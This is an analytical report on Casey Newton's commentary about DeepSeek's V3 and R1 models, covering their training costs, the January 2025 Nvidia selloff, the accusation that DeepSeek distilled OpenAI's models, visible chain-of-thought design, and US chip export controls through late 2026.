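# Casey Newton on DeepSeek, chip export controls and the US–China AI race

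## What did DeepSeek release in January 2025, and why did markets fall?

Casey Newton is a technology journalist in San Francisco and the founder of Platformer, a newsletter about technology and democracy. He started it in October 2020, after a long stretch as Silicon Valley editor of The Verge, and says on his website, *Casey Newton*, that it has more than 200,000 readers a week. From 2022 he also hosted the New York Times podcast Hard Fork with Kevin Roose, then a Times columnist. Dragomir reported in *‘Hard Fork’ Podcast Hosts Sign with UTA* that they planned to end it in August 2026 and form their own company. Their new show about AI, Machine Gods, runs twice a week on the American public radio network NPR (2026), which announced it in September 2026. Newton discloses at the top of his columns on AI that his partner works at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. The partner,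 now his fiancé, started there as a software engineer in January 2025. In Platformer's *Ethics policy*, Newton writes that he will not use his partner as a source and that they keep separate finances except for household expenses. Anthropic competes with the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the disclosure is directly relevant to Newton's writing about DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek and its models

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng, an engineer born in 1985, founded it in 2023 as a side project of High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which used AI to make trading decisions. The fund gave DeepSeek a head start in hardware. Liang began accumulating thousands of chips from the American company Nvidia as early as 2021, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an analysis for Stanford University. He hired mostly new graduates of Chinese universities. He told a Chinese interviewer,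 cited by Rai and Purnell (2025) in *What is China’s DeepSeek*, that the company was held back by US restrictions on the best chips, not by a lack of money.

Those restrictions are export controls, US rules that limit the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. After the first round in October 2022, Nvidia designed the H800, a version of its H100 chip that fell just below the limits. Quartz described the main difference as deliberately slower communication between chips, which matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. A year later, the US government tightened the limits to cover the H800, and Nvidia began offering Chinese customers the H20 instead. The H20 is worse at training, the process that builds a model, but Mok notes that it is still capable at inference, the process of running the finished model to answer users.

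DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and published it in December 2024. A language model like V3 is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion to process each token (a word or fragment of a word), so it needs far less computation than its size suggests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two other ways the engineers made training more efficient. They did much of the arithmetic in a low-precision number format, which takes less memory and runs faster. They also scheduled the work so that chips kept computing while data moved between them, which avoided most of the delay from slow connections. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading American models of the time.

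V3 is an open-weight model (DeepSeek and much of the press say "open source"), which means DeepSeek published the trained parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run or modify it. A company in California can therefore run a DeepSeek model on its own servers without sending any data to China. But DeepSeek stores the data of people who use its app on Chinese servers.

R1, the model that caused the alarm, followed on 20 January 2025, also with open weights. It is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in text, called its chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI already sold a reasoning model, o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explained how DeepSeek had built a comparable one, using a method simple enough to set out here.

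They began with the base version of V3 and a supply of problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward *r* for a correct final answer, plus a reward for marking off its reasoning in the required format. The training program then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

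Suppose, ignoring the format reward, that four of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, while the other twelve score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes text like the correct attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. Nobody showed the model what good reasoning looks like, but its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of thought also grew much longer and included more checking and backtracking.

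This first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the team added thousands of examples written in a more conversational style, a reward for sticking to one language, and later rounds of training on writing and general questions. The finished model scored 79.8% on AIME, against the 79.2% that OpenAI had reported for o1. It trailed o1 on a test of graduate-level science, 71.5% to 75.7%, and on a test of factual recall, 30.1% to 47.0%. The description "comparable to o1" was fair for mathematics and competitive programming but overstated R1's general knowledge.

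Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Guo and colleagues trained existing open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1-style reasoning. They acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may itself have learned from those models indirectly. They write that they did not include such material on purpose.

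Most people first encountered R1 through DeepSeek's free chatbot app, which came out on 11 January, according to a post quoted in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*. The app showed its chain of thought before each answer. In Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story*, Newton compared this to an assistant who tells you what they think you want, and how they plan to do it, before starting the task. Attention grew slowly, perhaps because R1 came out on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. Every's *DeepSeek’s Big Week* dates the wider American coverage from a New York Times article three days later. By 25 January people had downloaded the app 1.6 million times. On Monday 27 January it was the most downloaded free app on Apple's iPhone store, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company upending the stock market?* (2025).

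### The $5.6 million figure

The belief that DeepSeek had caught up for a tiny fraction of the usual cost rested largely on a figure of about $5.6 million, which was for V3, not R1. DeepSeek's engineers calculated it by multiplying the total hours their H800 chips had run by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. Guo and colleagues did the same calculation for R1 in a later, expanded version of the R1 paper.

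| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

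The chip-hours are at least consistent with DeepSeek's other disclosures. It trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which supply 49,152 chip-hours a day when running continuously. At that rate, the main run would have taken about 54 days, and DeepSeek reported that it took less than two months. The hourly rental price affects the total most. At $3 an hour, V3 would have cost $8.4 million.

R1's own cost of $294,000 looks very small, but R1 was built on V3, and the two together cost just under $5.9 million. Investors did not have the R1 figure in January 2025, and many commentators attributed V3's cost to R1.

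The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the calculation covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The calculation also leaves out salaries and the purchase price of the chips. It treats the chips as rented by the hour, although DeepSeek had bought thousands of them. Mok cites reports that the company owned 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and puts their cost at close to $80 million, about 14 times the headline figure. The final tuning of V3 used outputs from an early model in the R1 series, but the 5,000 hours counted for that stage do not include the work of building that model.

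Estimates of the full cost vary enormously. Unnamed experts told Reuters that the chips behind DeepSeek's earlier work could have cost more than $1 billion. That is a guess by people without access to the company's books, and Mok found no substantive evidence against DeepSeek's own accounting. The $5.6 million is best read as a plausible estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful training run by a team that already knew what to do. An American company's annual data center budget, by contrast, covers buildings and chips that last for years, and inference as well as training.

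### The fall of 27 January

On the Monday that the app reached number one, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost $589 billion in market value. The Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* describes this as the largest one-day loss for any company in history. Shares in ASML, the Dutch firm that makes chip-manufacturing machines, also fell. Lovely, in *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*, puts the losses across the market at nearly $1 trillion. On Tuesday Nvidia's shares rose by about 9%. Because that gain started from a lower base, it recovered a little under half of the loss and left the shares roughly 10% below their Friday price.

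When markets fell, V3's cost had already been public for a month and R1 for a week. But more people had started paying attention, and investors who had never read a DeepSeek paper had to decide over a weekend what cheap Chinese models meant for the companies they owned.

Investors worried mainly about chips. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they had bet that better AI would require growing numbers of increasingly advanced processors. Microsoft and Meta had each committed at least $65 billion in capital spending for the year, largely for AI infrastructure. If a Chinese company could match OpenAI with about 2,000 chips that the US government considered weak enough to export, perhaps the big buyers were ordering far too many, and Nvidia's future sales might not justify its share price. Semafor's *Chinese AI model shakes Big Tech* (2025) also reported that investors were reassessing the tech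 giants' plans for huge data centers.

Investors also worried about profit margins. By Lovely's figure, R1 cost users about 27 times less than o1. That figure compares inference prices and is separate from the $5.6 million, though people often confused the two. Because R1's weights were free to download, any company with suitable servers could offer it too, and competition would push the price towards the cost of running it. OpenAI and Anthropic would then struggle to charge enough to recover what they spent on training. Both companies were private, so nervous investors could not sell shares in them on the stock exchange, but they could sell shares in the firms that supplied or funded them.

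The day's trading partly followed this logic. Nvidia had the most to lose from cheaper AI because it sells the chips. Meta had something to gain, since it buys chips in bulk and gave away its own models, and its shares recovered during the session to close higher.

But the argument was weak in assuming that cheaper models would mean fewer chips. When a resource becomes more efficient to use, people often use more of it in total. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and some analysts raised it at the time. R1's design was one reason to expect this effect, because a reasoning model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of chain of thought before it answers a hard question, and every token takes computation. A model that is cheap to train can still need many chips once millions of people use it. Liang's own complaint about chips also suggested that demand for them would continue, and it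 fed a separate dispute over whether export controls were working.

Newton was more cautious than investors in judging DeepSeek's importance. According to the summary of his first column on the company, on Platformer's *DeepSeek* page, it had rattled Silicon Valley, but how much had changed was still an open question.

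## How important did Newton think R1 was?

On the Monday that Nvidia's shares fell, Newton and Roose discussed DeepSeek in an unscheduled episode of the podcast Hard Fork, *Your Guide to the DeepSeek Freakout* (2025). Roose called R1 "a big moment in the history of AI development". Newton agreed that it was a big deal, but he was less alarmed than the people he had spoken to that morning and thought some of them were concluding more than the evidence supported. Roose said his social media feeds were full of comparisons to Sputnik and asked Newton to make the case for calm.

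### Newton's reasons for calm

Newton began by describing DeepSeek's cheap training as a significant technical achievement, but said that training and inference costs had been falling quickly for a long time and that most people in the field expected this to continue. He cited a chart by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, which showed that the cost of running a model of a given standard had in some cases dropped a thousandfold in a couple of years. That is roughly 32-fold a year. R1 cost users about 27 times less than OpenAI's o1, so on the steepest of these trends it represented about a year of normal progress. A commentator quoted in Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* similarly called DeepSeek's prices "notably cheap but not super cheap" and expected that OpenAI could match them quickly if it wanted to.

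Mollick's chart covers only inference, though, and investors were at least as worried about training, for which Newton gave no figures. A company like OpenAI also has little reason to be reassured by his argument. Lovely, in the newsletter Obsolete, pointed out that if American companies had already found similar efficiencies, a cheap rival would push down their prices without lowering their costs.

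Roose asked whether the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and Google should worry about spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers if a Chinese startup could copy their work three months later for very little. Newton replied that most of that money would not be wasted, because the chips that train a model can also run it for users. As more people used AI, the companies with the most chips could serve them and build businesses on that. He used the same point to defend export controls. The argument is a better defense of companies that own data centers than of companies that sell access to a model. R1's weights were free, but running them for millions of people still took servers, which Microsoft could rent out whichever model a customer preferred.

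Newton's remaining reason was that DeepSeek had built on much more expensive work done in the United States. He said the project was cheap for DeepSeek partly "because it was expensive for everyone else", and he called much of it a "fancy ripping off" of American techniques.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

Later that week OpenAI made a more specific accusation, saying there was evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Microsoft together began investigating whether DeepSeek had misused the service that gives outside programmers access to those models. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said "they cheated", according to Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital.

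Newton reported the accusation on the next regular episode of Hard Fork, *DeepSeek DeepDive + Hands-On With Operator + Hot Mess Express!* (2025), without much sympathy for OpenAI. He said listeners could only imagine how the company felt about someone using its data without payment or consent. The hosts then disclosed that the New York Times, which published the podcast, was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for allegedly using its articles in the same way.

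Even if the accusation was true, it would explain more about V3 than about R1's reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought, so anyone collecting its answers would have found little reasoning to copy. R1-Zero learned mainly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek did know that a reasoning model was possible and roughly how well one could perform, which saves a follower from a lot of dead ends. But OpenAI had not published the details of how it trained o1, so DeepSeek's engineers still had to find a method that worked, and then they published it. "Ripping off" seems too harsh for that part of the work.

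### How much is a short lead worth?

Open-weight models had usually been a little behind the big labs' best models. Meta's Llama models, the strongest before DeepSeek's, were not as good as what OpenAI and Google sold. Newton conceded to Roose that R1 showed open-weight developers could now catch up faster, which made it harder for any lab to protect its lead. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, agreed about the speed, writing that DeepSeek had an initial version of R1 only a couple of months after OpenAI released o1, and that Chinese companies had taken far longer to catch up in previous years.

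On 31 January Newton said that DeepSeek had made an efficient version of something American companies had trained nine to 12 months earlier. OpenAI first offered o1 to the public in September 2024, about four months before R1's release. Both figures could be right, because labs often finish training a model well before they release it. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are still American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind.

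Roose doubted that a lead of this length was worth much. An acquaintance at one of the big AI companies had told him that customers were already asking about switching from OpenAI to DeepSeek if it would cut their costs by 80%. On the second episode, he said he did not see what the United States would gain from a six-month lead if China had equivalent technology at the end of it. He also wondered whether people who insisted that chips still mattered were trying to reassure themselves, since more efficient models might one day run on a MacBook.

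Roose's case also relied on a doubtful comparison. On the first episode, he said training V3 cost something like 100 times less than training an equivalent OpenAI model, though he warned listeners not to take DeepSeek's figure at face value. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen called such comparisons unfair because DeepSeek's figure covered only the final training run.

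The second episode's guest, Jordan Schneider, runs ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology. His view was closer to Newton's, and he was not sure that so much had changed. Chinese engineers were very good, he said, so people should expect them to follow American models quickly. He thought the longer competition would be over running AI at scale, which takes a great many chips, and over how well each society adapted to using it. But he corrected Newton's description of DeepSeek's work as mainly optimization, saying that labs need giant data centers to run the experiments they use to decide what to try next.

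Later usage figures suggest that the customers Roose described mattered less than he thought, at least in the first months. An article on a Tufts University website cites a study by OpenRouter, a service through which programmers can use many companies' models. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, kept roughly 75% of usage, measured in tokens, after DeepSeek's launch. Chinese open-weight models gained mostly at the expense of other countries' open-weight models. OpenRouter sees only part of the market, and the figures exclude companies that run a model on their own servers. Still, the figures are consistent with Roose's view, also discussed that Monday, that Meta had the most to fear because DeepSeek was doing what Meta did for a fraction of the cost. Newton had no reporting of his own on this, but he believed a report in The Information, a technology publication, that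 Meta was alarmed and had set up four "war rooms" to respond.

### Jevons and the demand for chips

Late on the Sunday night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had posted that the Jevons paradox was striking again and that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became cheaper. When Roose asked him about the post, Newton explained that greater efficiency increases demand, "canceling out a lot of the efficiency gains", an idea he knew from an earlier guest, Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face. The hosts agreed that Nadella might be right, but also that Microsoft's chief executive would be expected to say exactly this while investors were selling the company's stock.

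Newton's definition was weaker than the one Nadella needed. If each answer takes a tenth of the computation it used to, and people ask for five times as many answers, they need only half the original computation, and chip sales fall. Demand for chips grows only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers. Greater efficiency doesn't guarantee that, so the only way to find out was to watch what people did.

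Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave one reason to expect the larger increase. On an earnings call in late February 2025, he said that reasoning models could use 100 times more computing power (Salon, 2025). Huang had an obvious interest in saying so, but Nvidia's sales soon supported his claim. Its revenue was $57 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, up from $35 billion a year earlier. DeepSeek had not caused the collapse in chip demand that investors feared. It is harder to say whether cheaper models caused the growth, because the big American companies were also training larger models and building products that use far more computation per task.

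### Why the app felt different

In his second column on DeepSeek, Newton gave two familiar reasons for its success: R1 was free and about as good as o1, and it came from China when many Americans thought Chinese AI was much further behind. His third reason, and his most original idea about DeepSeek, was that the app let people read the chain of thought.

Newton had been interested for two years in what he called AI's missing user interface. A chatbot presents people with an empty box, and they have to learn what it can do by trial and error. His example in Platformer was Pi, a chatbot from the startup Inflection. Inflection had trained Pi to handle sensitive, emotional questions but conveyed this only through colors and fonts, and Pi never caught on. On the podcast, he compared using a chatbot to throwing a penny into a fountain and making a wish. With DeepSeek, users could see how the model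 had interpreted their question, so they had a better idea of what to ask next.

Newton tested this by giving ChatGPT and DeepSeek the same question about two technologies for social networks. Both took about 13 seconds. ChatGPT displayed a few snippets of two or three words, such as "comparing protocols". DeepSeek displayed more than 500 words, in which it went over each technology and checked whether it was mixing them up. Newton found this "disarmingly humble". A design blogger who quoted the Platformer column connected the visible reasoning to Jakob Nielsen's 1994 rule of software design that a system should keep users informed about what is going on.

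One question put to two chatbots cannot show why millions of people downloaded an app, particularly a free one that was getting heavy news coverage. The chain of thought shown to users is also text generated by the model, and it may leave out things that influenced the answer. It can still be useful in the way Newton described, because the first few lines will often show when the model has misunderstood the question.

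Newton said on the podcast that he suspected all the AI companies would copy the feature. He was largely right, and it happened quickly. In February 2025 OpenAI began showing users a much fuller account of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic made Claude's reasoning visible when it released its first model with that ability. Google had started before R1 came out, with an experimental model in December 2024, a month after DeepSeek first showed its own reasoning in a preview. But OpenAI showed only a summary and kept the original text hidden, and by May 2025 Google and Anthropic were also using summaries. One likely reason was to keep competitors from training on the full text. DeepSeek had just demonstrated, with its six small distilled models, how much a developer can gain by training on another model's reasoning.

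### The virtual-coworker test

On 31 January Newton also said he would think America was losing if China were "first one out of the gate with a virtual coworker", or with a truly phenomenal agent, meaning software that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. He did not think so just because China was catching up quickly and cheaply.

Later in the episode he explained that the big labs were trying to build a digital worker that a company could hire. He expected engineers to come first, because models were already good at writing code, and consultants, lawyers and doctors to follow. The best available agents were a long way from this. Newton had paid $200 to try Operator, an agent that OpenAI had released the week before. He asked it to buy groceries, and it started searching for milk in Des Moines, Iowa. After he steered it to a shop in San Francisco, where he lives, it entered the shop's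 address as the delivery address. But he noted that OpenAI reported a score of 38.1% on a standard test of computer use, on which Anthropic had scored 14.9% three months earlier.

The test is fairly specific, but it measures only who gets there first. A Chinese company that always arrived three months later would never pass it, and Roose argued that a delay of three or six months might not matter.

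Newton soon had candidates to judge. His next Platformer column after the two on DeepSeek, "ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent", was about an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. In March 2025, the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect launched Manus, an agent that could use websites much as Operator did. Schneider said on ChinaTalk that it seemed more competitive than similar products. But according to BGR, Manus failed when TechCrunch reporters tried to use it to order food, book a flight from New York to Japan and reserve a table at a restaurant. Newton wrote about the launch in Platformer's *Manus of the hour*, whose subtitle refers to a "hype cycle".

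Manus came out after Operator, so it would not have met Newton's test even if it had worked perfectly. It was also only partly Chinese. One of its developers said it ran on Claude and on modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, as Fortune (2025) reported.

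## Did R1 show that chip export controls had failed?

Newton did not think R1 showed that the export controls had failed, even though the Chinese model had matched o1 at mathematics after the United States had spent more than two years trying to keep the best AI chips out of China. He made the point briefly on Hard Fork on 27 January 2025, while explaining to Roose why big data centers would keep their value. DeepSeek "would love to have all of these chips", he said, both for big training runs and to serve the demand it was generating.

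### What Newton's argument shows

His remark leaves out several steps. DeepSeek had trained its model cheaply, but it needed more computing power for each new user, and the app was gaining users by the million. A company in that position would use more and better chips if it could buy them, and the export controls stopped it from buying the best ones. The controls were therefore still limiting DeepSeek, however good R1 was.

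Liang's own complaint about chips supports this, and it is good evidence against the view that R1 had made advanced chips unimportant. But it does not show that the controls had slowed China down, because every AI company wants more chips, including OpenAI, which can buy any chip Nvidia sells. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built without the controls, so their effect can't be measured.

Newton also did not say that the United States should keep the controls. Someone could accept his whole argument and still oppose them, perhaps because they cost American companies sales or encourage China to make its own chips.

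R1 was a poor test of the controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until the US tightened the rules in 2023, so V3's performance is weak evidence of how a Chinese lab would manage without such chips. Elon Musk and others suspected that DeepSeek also had smuggled chips. When Roose raised this on the 31 January episode of Hard Fork, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk replied that it was "kind of impossible to know" and a question for US intelligence. If Musk was right, enforcement had failed, but DeepSeek's success would be further evidence that good chips matter.

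### The chip China could still buy

Schneider shared Newton's view that computing power would decide who could offer AI to large numbers of people. He called export controls an important part of America's "strategic arsenal" and said it would break his heart if Trump traded China access to ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines for soybean sales. But he thought the gap between the chips available in the West and in China was not that big. China could still buy Nvidia's H20, which he called "basically world-class" at running AI for users.

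The H20 is good at this because of its memory. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory, and that often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 does arithmetic at only about 15% of the speed of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip when the controls began, but its memory is slightly faster. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Schneider in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that the government draws lines and new chips appear right below them, which he called "the typical game."

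This weakens the half of Newton's argument about meeting user demand. In January 2025 the rules mainly limited training, and DeepSeek could legally buy a chip well suited to inference. It still ran so short of server capacity in February that it stopped selling API credit to outside programmers for nearly three weeks. The shortage Newton described was real, but export controls did not necessarily cause it, since a company whose audience grows that fast can run out of any chip.

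### Would efficiency make chips matter less?

Roose suggested that a powerful model might one day run on a MacBook, and asked Schneider whether anyone could then control its spread. Schneider thought DeepSeek might have made that future 10 percentage points more likely, but he still considered it improbable. He said Nvidia's shares had fallen by about 15%, whereas he would have expected a 95% fall if chips no longer mattered. A share price is weak evidence, especially from a week when investors were guessing. A better reply to Roose is that efficiency also helps companies with many chips, because the techniques that let today's model run on a laptop also let the owner of a large data center train a stronger one.

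Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, based his case on that idea in an essay published on 29 January. He argued that AI companies put their savings from efficiency into building smarter models, so they keep spending more. He expected that a system smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. Someone would most likely build one in 2026 or 2027, he wrote, and if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. He concluded that DeepSeek's skill made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". NBC DFW reported that Amodei also wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries.

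Amodei went well beyond Newton, who had said only that R1 was not evidence of failure. Amodei's conclusion also depends on a forecast of how much computing the most powerful systems will need, and on nobody stealing a finished model. China could in principle copy the weights of an American system without training one, but it would still need many chips to run the stolen model widely. This makes Newton's point about inference more important to Amodei's case than the point about training.

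Anthropic had a commercial interest in export controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors, and Amodei had called for stronger ones weeks before the DeepSeek panic. Newton's argument somewhat helps Anthropic's position, so listeners had good reason to want him to disclose his tie to the company, which he did on the 31 January episode. But he made the argument two days before Amodei's essay came out, and it rests on DeepSeek's need for chips, which Liang had described himself.

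### Did scarcity make DeepSeek better?

Newton did not address critics' argument that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), also published on 29 January, made this argument and added that overly broad controls cost American companies sales abroad while doing little for US leadership in AI.

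The V3 team's work to get around the H800's slow connections gives this some support, since the engineers would have had less reason to do it with unrestricted H100s.

However, the argument holds only if scarcity helped DeepSeek more than it hurt. A lab with more chips can run more of the experiments that Schneider had mentioned. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could apply them on much larger clusters. The critics are probably right that the controls encouraged some clever engineering, but that does not mean DeepSeek was better off with fewer chips, and Liang evidently did not think it was. A week later, RAND's commentary *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) drew a different conclusion from the same events and called for "smarter" controls.

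### From the H20 ban to the H200

Over the next two years, the US government repeatedly changed its mind about which chips China could have. A limited search, which did not cover the full archives of Platformer and Hard Fork, found no comment from Newton on any of these decisions. His argument from January 2025 is still useful for judging them.

In April 2025, the Trump administration closed the gap that Schneider had described by restricting exports to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 chip. Nvidia told investors that it would take a $5.5 billion charge, and its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2025). This was the first time the rules had seriously limited China's purchases of Nvidia chips for inference, so Newton's point about serving demand fits this period better than the one in which he made it. In *Trump’s restrictions on Nvidia’s China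 sales may not be enough*, Kahn (2025) doubted that the ban would achieve its purpose.

The halt in H20 shipments lasted about three months. Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* recounts that in July the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume them. By mid-August, Nvidia was to pay the US government 15% of the revenue. Guests on a Lawfare podcast discussed whether this was a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

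The administration hoped to keep China dependent on American technology. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argued that this goal clashed with Beijing's drive for self-reliance, which the Biden administration's controls had already intensified. China was also publicly playing down its interest in the H20, according to Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025). This complicates Newton's claim a little, because a Chinese lab may want American chips while its government wants it to buy Chinese ones.

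In December 2025, Trump went further and decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, the best chip of its previous generation, while still withholding the newer Blackwell chips. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China did not plan to make anything as good for two years.

Newton's argument cannot settle whether these sales were wise, because supporters of the sales and supporters of the controls both assume that Chinese companies want American chips. They disagree about whether the United States gains more by selling the chips or withholding them.

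### Smuggled and rented chips

By late 2026, the larger question was whether the controls were keeping even the chips they still banned from Chinese companies. In June, officials worried that Chinese firms had obtained Blackwell chips through subsidiaries abroad, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably made up almost half of China's AI computing power. Chinese companies get remote access by renting chips in a data center in, say, Malaysia, and using them over the internet. The Singapore company Megaspeed had bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

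The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that is about a million chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supports the estimate with trade records. China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, but the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost.

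Jensen Huang had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. On 1 December 2026, he admitted under oath to House lawmakers that some Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, according to the committee's senior Democrat, cited in *Jensen Huang's Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him* (Serrano, 2026). Huang had resigned on 12 November amid a scandal over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive and returned 11 days later. Machine Gods released an episode called "Jensen Huang Is Back", but the same search found no account of what Newton said on it. Roose discussed the week's hearings in NPR's *Looking back at a rocky week for NVIDIA* (2026).

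Smuggling on this scale supports Newton's premise, since companies would not go to such trouble for chips they did not need. But it also makes his conclusion harder to defend. If nearly half of China's computing power came from chips the controls were meant to block, the controls were failing for a reason unrelated to R1's efficiency.

The government responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centers in other countries. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,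 Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a license.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which for one chip is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

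989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which do this arithmetic as fast as H100s, so the limit is equivalent to a little over a third of that cluster. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power for experiments or a modest service, but not enough to repeat V3's training run in the same time.

Chinese companies reacted as one would expect from Newton's argument. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, and expected the rules to slow the development of Chinese models. The companies made these forecasts within days of the rules, and companies that want the rules relaxed have a reason to stress the damage.

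### Moonshot runs short

A more direct test came from the Chinese company Moonshot, which stopped taking new subscribers within days of launching its Kimi K3 model because it did not have enough computing capacity. Newton had described a similar situation about 18 months earlier, in which a Chinese lab could catch up on quality and still lack the chips to build a business on its success.

Export controls probably made Moonshot's shortage harder to fix, even if a sudden rush of customers started it. The case does not prove that the controls caused the shortage, because American companies run short of chips too. In March 2025, OpenAI temporarily limited image generation in ChatGPT because demand was overwhelming its chips. But OpenAI could order more of Nvidia's best chips, while Moonshot had to rely on what the rules allowed, on Chinese chips or on renting abroad.

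A shortage of chips also limits an open-weight developer's income more than it limits the spread of its models. When DeepSeek could not serve everyone who wanted R1, American companies could run the model on their own servers, using chips that DeepSeek was not allowed to buy.

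## Does competition with China justify looser AI safety rules?

On the 27 January episode of Hard Fork, Roose said that R1 refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. He thought that if Chinese companies took the lead, Chinese censorship might become part of AI and be very hard to undo. Newton agreed, but said his "eyebrows arch up a little bit" whenever anyone brought up China in connection with AI. He urged caution about people who use China's existence as a reason to speed up AI dramatically, because many of them had made investments that would "pay off handsomely" in a long conflict with China.

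Newton objected to the race framing, the argument that the United States must build AI faster or regulate it less because China would otherwise win. He objected to the people making the argument and left open whether they were right.

### Who gains from the race?

Newton named nobody, but the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had provided a prominent example the day before by calling R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*, added that China might be about to overtake the United States. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI startups and has backed the weapons maker Anduril, so it at least partly fits Newton's description.

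A few days later, Alex Rampell, a partner at the firm, wrote in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025) that the Biden administration had tried to restrict computing power and open models but "ended up just limiting America's lead". He blamed overregulation in China for a collapse in the number of new startups there, and wanted the United States to keep its own regulatory burdens low. He welcomed R1 because Americans could use it. The financial interest here differs slightly from the one Newton described, because AI startups benefit from light regulation and free models even if the two countries never come into conflict.

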